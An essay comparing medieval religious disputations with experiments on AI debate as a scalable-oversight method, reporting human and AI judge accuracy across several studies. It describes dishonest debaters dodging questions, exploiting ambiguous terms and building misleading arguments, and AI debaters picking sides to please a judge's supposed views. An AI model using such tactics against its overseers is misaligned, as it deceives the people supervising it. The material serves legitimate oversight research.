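Ramon Llull, a largely self-taught nobleman born in Majorca around 1232, wanted to convert Jews and Muslims but thought the friars argued badly. "There is no end to disputes based on authorities," he wrote, meaning authoritative texts. Bonner's *The Interreligious Disputation, Ramon Llull’s Ingenious Solution* illustrates this with the Barcelona disputation. One speaker says a text proves his case, the other replies that his own side reads it differently, and both can leave thinking they have won.

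Hames (2005), in *Quia nolunt dimittere credere pro credere, sed credere per intelligere*, takes his title from Llull's principle that people should give up a belief only for understanding, and not merely for another belief. Llull therefore proposed to argue from premises that all sides accepted. He called his method the Art, and gave a simple version of it in the *Book of the Gentile and the Three Wise Men*. In the story, a philosopher who has never heard of God meets a Jew, a Christian and a Muslim in a forest. The three wise men have just learned a way of testing religious claims:

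1. They start with seven attributes of God, such as goodness, greatness and eternity, and with seven virtues and seven vices.
2. They combine these in pairs. The seven attributes alone give 21 pairs.
3. They follow ten conditions for comparing the pairs. God's attributes and the virtues must agree with one another and conflict with the vices. The first condition is that one must always attribute the greatest nobility to God.
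4. They accept whichever claim fits a pair best.

For example, one wise man uses the pair "greatness" and "power" to argue that God created the world. God would need more power to make so great a world from nothing than if it had always existed, so creation fits the pair better. The speaker is the Jew, but he quotes no texts, and any of the three wise men could have made the argument.

The Gentile is much closer than King James to the judge that AI debate needs. He has no stake in any of the three religions, and he is the only person who may interrupt with questions. At the end he summarises all three cases so well that the wise men are delighted. But when he is about to announce his choice, they ask him not to, because they would rather each believe the Gentile chose his religion and go on debating among themselves. Without a verdict, nobody gains merely by persuading the judge. AI debate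 cannot copy this, because the training reward depends on a verdict.

### Would the Gentile still need an expert?

Llull's method needs no translator, because the Gentile can think about greatness and power for himself without having to trust anyone's reading of the Talmud.

Llull later claimed that the ten conditions proved Christianity true, and Bonner explains how he built his case into the premises. Under the first condition, Llull could argue that an idle God would be less noble than an active one. He then argued that God's activity produces the Trinity within God and the Incarnation outside him. A Jew who accepted the condition because it sounded harmless had accepted the premise Llull needed. *Transmission of the works of Ramon Llull* notes that he presented the Art as neutral, but its conclusions always confirmed the Catholic creed. Fictional judges also tend to agree with the writers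 who invent them. In the *Kuzari*, for example, which the Jewish poet Judah Halevi wrote in the 1140s, a pagan king listens to representatives of three religions and philosophy, and becomes a Jew.

The reasoning is also hard for a layperson to check. Llull held that if God's goodness is never idle, there must eternally be something that makes good, something that can be made good, and the act of making good. He identified these three with the persons of the Trinity. It takes a philosopher to say whether that follows, so the judge still depends on an expert, though of a different kind.

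Solomon ibn Adret, a student of Nahmanides, wrote a reply to an unnamed Christian scholar whom Hames identifies as Llull. The scholar had cited a midrash in which God creates the world under three names, which he took to be the Trinity. Ibn Adret answered that the names stood for judgment, mercy and the two combined. A world under judgment alone would perish at the first sin, and under mercy alone there would be no difference between good people and sinners. He added that a verse in Genesis about the creation uses only two of the names, although the Christian theory requires all three. According to Hames, ibn Adret wanted to show that the Christian explanation was not the only possible one. If Hames has identified the scholar correctly, Llull was again in the kind of textual dispute he had said would never end.

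Shared premises can also be false. Bonner's examples of what all three religions accepted as fact include seven planets revolving around the earth and a world made of four elements. If both debaters share a mistake, as two copies of one AI model may, neither will warn the judge about it.

Llull's method protected him from a hostile audience no better than skill in argument had protected Nahmanides. Around 1292 Llull went to Tunis, where the ruler was Muslim and the Christian was now the one at risk, and offered to become a Muslim if the scholars there could prove their religion. By his own account he defeated them in argument. Some important Muslims then called for his execution, and he left on a ship under orders never to return.

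A university master who determined a question did not need to avoid authoritative texts, because he knew them well enough to judge how much weight each deserved. His students accepted both the texts and his right to decide, so he could end the kind of dispute that Llull thought endless. Jews and Christians shared no such master. The Paris masters who helped condemn the Talmud in 1248 held the right office, but they belonged to one side, and the rabbis had no reason to accept their decision.

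A knowledgeable judge can also decide that neither side has proved its case. The Dominican Ramon Martí, whom Hames describes as a product of the university world, held that reason could disprove other religions but could not prove Christian doctrine. In a dialogue by the twelfth-century logician Peter Abelard, a philosopher debates a Jew and then a Christian before Abelard, who never gives a verdict. An unqualified judge who must name a winner has to pick one even when both debaters have failed to make their case.

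## Experiments with human judges

Unlike the disputations, experiments can show how often a judge was right. Early tests with human judges mostly failed. Several later ones succeeded, partly because they gave the judges something easier to check.

### Physics puzzles at OpenAI, 2019

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people about physics puzzles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains why an AI company would do this. If you pay a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson, you reward lazy and wrong answers that look good. If rules can't get honest answers from human experts, similar rules probably won't work on AI systems with greater expertise.

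One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

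Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They first planned to use online workers, but worried that they would rush, so they switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues do not report how often the judges were right.

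They do describe how dishonest debaters avoided being exposed. The debate is supposed to narrow to the flaw that the honest side points out, but a dishonest debater could prevent this by ignoring a question or pretending not to understand it. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still be the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side asked what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way, so that a series of true statements led to a wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent their time attacking such an argument instead of making their own.

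The team therefore forced the debates to narrow. Each new round dealt with one objection to one claim from the round before, and the last round decided the whole debate. This is close to the procedure described in the theory, but it let the dishonest debater exploit ambiguity. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define every term, so he could decide later what he had meant.

One debate concerned an iceberg with air trapped inside it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does sink lower, but the total displacement does not change, so the tub does not overflow. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the ice alone if challenged on the sinking, and the ice and air together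 if challenged on the overflow. A judge could not just punish vagueness, because the honest debater had the same 250-character limit and was vague too. The royal judge at Barcelona made a similar shift when he answered the objection about the date in the ox story.

The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may put a question to a copy of the opponent as it was earlier in the debate, before it knew which part of its argument would come under attack. The honest side can ask such a copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air:

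- If the copy says that it does not, the honest side attacks the step from sinking to overflowing.
- If the copy says that it does, the honest side attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, since the air escapes.
- If different copies give different answers, the honest side shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only when a debater quotes from it. The OpenAI team was working with people, who can't be copied as an AI model can, so one version of its rules had the players return to an earlier round if somebody's answer had changed, correct the answer and replay the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing player could otherwise keep going back indefinitely.

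Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination lets an ideal debate settle problems beyond PSPACE. They report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but they support this with a few worked examples rather than a measured improvement. They then encountered obfuscated arguments, a problem that cross-examination does not solve.

### Arguments about a story the judge can read

Researchers at New York University and elsewhere then tested debate on reading comprehension. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used difficult multiple-choice questions on texts of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. Fourteen professional writers argued for right or wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three extracts from the text as support. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

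The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story for each question. Sometimes they saw only the story, sometimes they also saw the extracts, and sometimes they saw the arguments as well. They did best with the story and the extracts, without the arguments. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments. Workers who reported reading the extracts were more accurate, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

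This was hardly a debate, since neither side had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each side. They also chose the best 16 of 32 judges from a trial and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges were right 75 per cent of the time with only the story and extracts, 73 per cent when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72 per cent when they saw the counter-arguments as well. The researchers then penalised mistakes more heavily, and judges abstained more often. They now gave a wrong answer about 13 or 14 per cent of the time whether or not they saw arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy among the questions that judges answered.

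In both experiments, the judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, which was probably a better use of a few minutes than reading the arguments of two strangers, one of whom was trying to mislead them. These judges were short of time, but they did not depend on the debaters as King James depended on Christiani and Nahmanides.

### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters wrote. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow, so the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

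Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, twelve of them from the university's debating team. Judges reached the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that no one could score above about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were faulty. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Judges of debates saw only about 3.5 per cent of the story, so their accuracy did not come from reading most of it piece by piece.

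The judge's score, which determined a place on a leaderboard but not pay, was

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who said "50 per cent" and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The average consultancy judge would therefore have scored better by giving that answer at the start, even though 74 per cent of consultancy verdicts were right. This is because the formula deducts far more for confident mistakes than for long sessions.

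Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters together, but nobody was there to point out what they omitted. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In 46 per cent of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Each of these percentages is based on only about 25 mistakes, but requiring judges to hear at least one reply would take little effort.

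Debate gave no advantage over consultancy when OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right in 78 per cent of the AI debates and 80 per cent of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and seldom dealt with the other side's points. It also lied so poorly that judges were right more often with a dishonest AI consultant (87 per cent) than with an honest one (74 per cent). The experiment was not perfectly controlled, since the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through and the participants changed over time.

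*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. The debaters, copies of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time with no help, 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. Judges who only read a finished transcript did as well as those who could question the debaters. Confident verdicts were more often right. In debates without questions, judges were at least 75 per cent confident in 65 per cent of their verdicts, and 94 per cent of those were right.

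Khan and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Persuasive skill helped the judge as long as an equally skilled opponent argued for the other answer. In human-judged debates, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because the debater had chosen quotations badly.

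These results depend on the quotations. Software compared each one with the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story in which its answer was right. They tested the effect of the quotations only on AI judges, which were less accurate when they saw arguments without quotations and most accurate when they saw quotations without arguments. The debaters' own words therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. This agrees with the first NYU experiment, where people did best with the extracts alone.

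A verified quotation would have been less useful at Paris in 1240, because the rabbis mostly conceded that Donin's passages existed and disputed what they meant. In the experiments, the judge could read the quotation, and the other debater could quote the sentence that followed it.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, which people are more likely to have strong feelings about than the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Of the judges, 34 held mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 were sceptical of those views. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. Each method had 448 sessions.

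| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. The 15.2-point advantage that the study reports for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made them less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

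Much of debate's advantage came from protecting judges against bad advice. When a consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9 per cent of their consultancies and 8.6 per cent of their debates.

The experiment was a milder test of bias than it may sound. The two groups were almost equally accurate before they heard any arguments, so a person's general view of the pandemic did little to predict whether they would judge a particular claim correctly. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks, and someone who trusts masks may still not know whether that is true.

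The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the debates in the roles of the human participants, with their backgrounds and beliefs. It was right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew which role it was playing. Without a role, GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the human participants.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which roughly half the participants would start with a false belief. For the topic of supersonic aircraft, participants first said whether anyone had ever built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable.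 Anyone who thinks such aircraft never existed is likely to choose the false statement.

Participants then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. In the debate about aircraft, one side cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that "doesn't functionally exist".

Of the 92 judges in the basic debate condition, 38 (41.3 per cent) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6 per cent) chose it afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If the same number had switched without regard to the truth, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, so the debate did more than make judges switch at random. Consultancy did not help its 80 judges, of whom 41 (51.3 per cent)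 were right before and 39 (48.8 per cent) after, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

With a final accuracy of 57.6 per cent, judges in the debate group still gave the wrong verdict in about two cases out of five. Their improvement was statistically significant, but with only 92 judges, the confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so it was not clearly better than chance. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and so had more room to improve. Among judges who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still below chance.

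Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had seen debated. The result was not significantly better than chance, but it might mean that the debate had corrected their view of the whole topic.

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate was still a useful signal of accuracy. Across the basic debates and those that people later discussed in groups, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 left little more than a quarter of the verdicts and increased accuracy only to 75 per cent. In Khan and colleagues'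 experiment, where judges had verified quotations, confident verdicts were much more reliable.

Other features of the design limit what these results show about supervising advanced AI. The researchers assigned the statements, whereas a dishonest AI system could choose the falsehood that judges were most likely to believe. The questions were about simple facts and did not require long chains of reasoning. The researchers drew on specialist sources for the statements, but no subject experts checked them.

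### Panels: voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted their votes. They formed the panels only during the analysis, so the members had not influenced one another as a panel.

The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figure after the debate was 65.3 per cent, the highest in the study for human judges. Weighting increased the number of correct panels from 45 to 47, which is too small a difference to show that it helps. Both percentages after the debate are close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

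A panel's accuracy depended much more on its members' initial beliefs than on how the researchers counted the votes. When most members had started with the correct general belief, the majority verdict was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when most had started with the false belief.

In another condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after the debate, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The discussion left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a separate group, each participant talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy in this group went from 54 per cent after the debate to 57 per cent after the conversation,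 a difference that could easily be chance.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues report mixed results, although they claim in their paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the decline was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

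Most of these models already knew many of the answers. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the false one, but neither change was significant by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more like the human judges. Its accuracy rose from 4 to 20 per cent when it started with the false belief.

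A model that follows an instruction to believe something may be a poor stand-in for a person who believes it. The judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may show how models handle conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of AI judges from 58 to 64 per cent when the panels mixed models from several companies, but panels of identical models became slightly less accurate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority with the right answer gave it up 16.5 per cent of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer changed to the right one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In mixed panels, the corresponding figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The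 mixed judges were also given different personal backgrounds in their instructions, so the experiment cannot show whether the variety of models or of backgrounds made the difference. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly improve their accuracy.

### Evidence the judge can check

The experiments used different questions, judges and rules, so comparing their percentages does not give an exact ranking of the methods. The table covers the experiments that reported accuracy for human judges.

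| Experiment | What the judge could use | Without debate | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, second experiment | The story itself, for up to five minutes | 75% | 72% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations from a hidden story | About 50% (guessing) | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
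| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Arguments that cited sources | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments and general knowledge | 41% | 58% | 49% |

Judges were most accurate when they could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it and the software confirmed that the quotations were real. Once a debater quoted the right sentence, an ordinary reader could see why it mattered. When judges could read the story themselves, the debaters had little to add. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment had no verified source, so unless they already knew about Concorde, they had to decide which side sounded more believable.

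In the physics debates, the judge could know everything relevant about the ice, the air and the water and still be unable to tell which argument was sound, and no quotation could have settled that. The contrast with the later studies also comes partly from the standard of success. The OpenAI team wanted more than 90 per cent, so neither 84 nor 88 per cent would have satisfied them. The later researchers compared debate with consultancy or with unaided judges, which is a less demanding standard.

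Hiding a story also leaves the judge with a gap in knowledge that is unusually easy to fill. Anyone who could judge the quotations could have answered most of the questions by reading the whole story, so the experiments nearly guaranteed the first of the six conditions, that the judge is competent on the final small question. An AI system may instead reason better than its supervisor, and both Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to that case. Michael and colleagues add that some expertise consists of patterns learned from many examples. Such an expert may be right and still have no short passage to show the judge.

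## Experiments with AI judges, and training debaters to win them over

People cannot judge every training debate, so AI models would have to judge most of them. In most experiments with AI judges, the judge is given the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it has the evidence but may not be able to use it.

### When a critic helps

In 2024, Kenton and other Google DeepMind researchers had strong models debate mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues report that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these experiments than in those with hidden stories, and they try to find out why.

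In their debates, a proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and may agree or disagree with it. A weaker model from the same developer then decides whether the solution is correct. The comparison, open consultancy, has no critic. The researchers used 976 programming problems, where a correct solution has to pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles, where it has to match a hidden grid exactly.

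They scored the judges by "macro-F1", because ordinary accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. The measure starts with two numbers for each kind of solution, correct and incorrect. Precision is the share of the judge's "correct" labels that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge labels "correct". The same definitions apply to incorrect solutions. For each kind,

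F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose that 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its F1 is 0.75 for correct solutions but zero for incorrect ones, since it never identifies any, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A perfect judge would score 1.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 0.14 to 0.16 for three of the five pairs of debater and judge. One of these gains, on the programming problems, shrank to about 0.07 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. They found no significant effect for the other two pairs, although the experiment could have missed a gain of 0.03 to 0.05.

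Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The drop matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

The extra text does not seem to explain the gains. On the programming problems, a second consultant defending its own solution did not help significantly, and it made the weakest judge worse. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

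A stronger judge benefited less from the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced one judge on the programming problems with a model as strong as the debaters, the judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 after consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 after debate. Debate's advantage therefore fell from 14 points to about 3.

### Testimony or a claim to check

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps a judge if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the criticism instead of taking the critic's word for it.

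The first requirement is stricter than it may sound. All the debaters, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing, were better at checking solutions than at producing them. But in those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at checking, or less than one point better, so it could give the judge little help.

The second requirement concerns what the judge does with an objection. If the critic says that a program fails when the input is zero and the proposer denies it, the judge can work through the program with that input or just decide whom to believe. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had worked something out for itself.

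| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (programming) | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
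| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (programming) | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge usually checked things for itself when it heard only one side, and mostly stopped doing so when it had two opinions to compare. Both approaches appear at Paris. Whoever wrote "let whoever wishes believe him" about Yechiel's explanation treated it as testimony. Odo treated Yechiel's defence of the law about Molech as an argument, and looked for the step that failed.

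This evidence for the second requirement is weaker than the table suggests. Both requirements held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so we cannot tell from these five pairs whether each is necessary. The table also covers only correct verdicts, and a judge may write out some working and still reach the verdict the critic argued for.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found signs of this in *When does debate help a weak judge?* For the first pair in the table, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would account for some of the drop. Even so, the researchers concluded that their judges, who had been told to verify the solution themselves, were likely "just rubber stamping" a better classifier, in which case the verdicts are only as good as the critic.

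The same update added mathematics problems and reported that judges did better after debate than after consultancy in five of eight combinations of model pair and subject. One of the five was gpt-oss on mathematics, where macro-F1 was 0.75 after debate and 0.68 after consultancy. But it was also 0.75 when the judge saw the solution without further argument. Here debate only avoided the harm that a consultant's speeches caused, much as it protected human judges from bad advice about COVID-19.

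A commenter on the update pointed out that macro-F1 can favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results and found that this could explain about one point of the 14-point gain on programming. Plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points for the three successful pairs in the table. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic free to agree has no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment shows how a weak judge uses honest help but gives little evidence of how it would cope with a liar.

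### Experts who settle the disagreement themselves

If a weak judge mostly adopts the better expert's opinion, it might make more sense to improve that opinion than to stage a contest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure of this kind, which they based on human mediation:

1. Two expert models answer a difficult multiple-choice question independently and disagree.
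2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the "crux", the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each revises its confidence, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this for up to five turns, or until they agree.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and answers the question.

In the debates used for comparison, neither expert could change its answer. The experiment used 620 questions from three advanced tests, with two pairs of experts and two weak judges. Without help, the judges were right about 20 per cent of the time. On average, they were right 49.2 per cent of the time after a debate, 57.0 per cent after the two experts explained their answers separately, and 62.1 per cent after the experts tried to resolve their disagreement.

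The judges contributed very little to the 62.1 per cent. The experts reached agreement on at least 96 per cent of the questions, and in the 607 such cases that the researchers report for one judge, it adopted the agreed answer 605 times. Ignoring the rare cases where the judge gave an answer that neither expert had proposed,

judge's accuracy ≈ P(experts agree on the right answer) + P(experts still disagree and the judge picks the right one)

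The second term can have little effect if the experts almost always agree. The better expert in each pair answered 64.6 per cent of these questions correctly on its own, so a judge who knew which expert to trust would have done slightly better without any discussion.

A judge seldom knows that, so the procedure is still useful when both experts want the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that they do, and accept that neither method protects a judge from dishonest experts. Honest experts can also talk each other into a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so more often than GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, and their discussions improved on debate by only 4 points on average, compared with 21 for the other pair. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than resolution, probably because these judges could learn from the conflict.

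### What debaters believe, and what they think the judge believes

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about what the debater believes, but most experiments record only whether the assigned answer is correct. A model that argues for a false answer it thinks is true is not lying, and may argue as well as its opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the difference in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

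Four models answered 300 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. A "belief" here is an answer that a model gives consistently, and the experiment does not depend on whether a model believes things as a person does.

Before choosing a side, each debater read a made-up description of its judge, whose supposed views conflicted with the debater's own. The researchers showed the description only to the debaters and instructed the judge to be objective. In one case, a model that had put duty before retribution was told that its judge was vengeful and favoured vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like, even though it went against their earlier answers.

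The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. This gives some support to the idea that insincere advocacy is harder, but the judge was also a language model and may have found the sincere side more convincing because it shared many of the debaters' moral views. When a different model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against a debater's beliefs as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody could say which verdicts were correct.

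Carro and colleagues also found that when the debaters spoke in turn, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Gerónimo had the same advantage in every session at Tortosa.

### Appeals before simulated courts

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested AI judges on fifteen real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They chose cases in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four models of different ability acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. The researchers gave these arguments to AI judges in 20 set-ups, which varied the model or how much it reasoned.

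The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. If a judge ignored the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would win half the time. If one advocate wins *m₁* of the *n* trials between two advocates and the other wins *m₂*, the judge's "persuadability" is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

which is how far the stronger advocate's share of wins rises above 50 per cent. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average, and between 63 and just over 90 per cent when the strongest advocate faced the weakest.

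This is close to a test we can only imagine for the disputations, in which the two sides exchange arguments. If an advocate wins 71 per cent of the time whichever side it argues, a side's chances rise from 29 to 71 per cent when that advocate replaces its opponent. But a judge in a real dispute should respond to arguments, and a stronger advocate may win because it noticed a better legal point. In all eight comparisons, an advocate given a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case won more often than a copy of itself without the summary. Legal substance therefore mattered somewhat, but the differences were small, and the experiment does not show how much of the rest was style.

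Kovařík and Carey's warning sign, a verdict that depends on the speaking order, can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between the strongest and weakest advocates. The winner changed in 11 per cent of trials with the most consistent judge and 58 per cent with the least consistent.

A judge that is hard to persuade may be either very competent or hardly competent at all. Stronger advocates had less influence on GPT-5-nano, a small model with its reasoning set to a minimum, than on any other judge in the study. Yet it was also the least steady judge, changing its verdict 82 per cent of the time when it heard only the side it had originally decided against. It seems to have been unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one, so two opposing arguments cancelled out. The large Gemini judges changed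 their verdicts only 7 to 11 per cent of the time in the same test, which suggests that they had reached a view of their own.

### Training against a judge that never changes

In all these experiments, the debaters don't learn from winning. Training lets them learn what works on a particular judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to argue about stories and found that judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt at debate training had shown no significant gain. The researchers assigned the answers that their debaters argued for. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the model produces its own answers, and the debate is meant to improve them.

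In this set-up, one model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker judge votes eight times, and the votes divide the reward between Alice and Bob. Each reasons privately before writing, and the judge sees only what they write. Their rewards sum to one, apart from penalties such as those for exceeding the word limit. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned more reward in each role, but the judge does not change.

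The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, so a weaker system was supervising a stronger one for most of the experiment. The researchers had correct answers to all the problems, but in debate training they used them only to measure the results. They compared debate with two other kinds of training. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique, and in the other, Alice's reward depended on whether her answer was correct.

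| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% |
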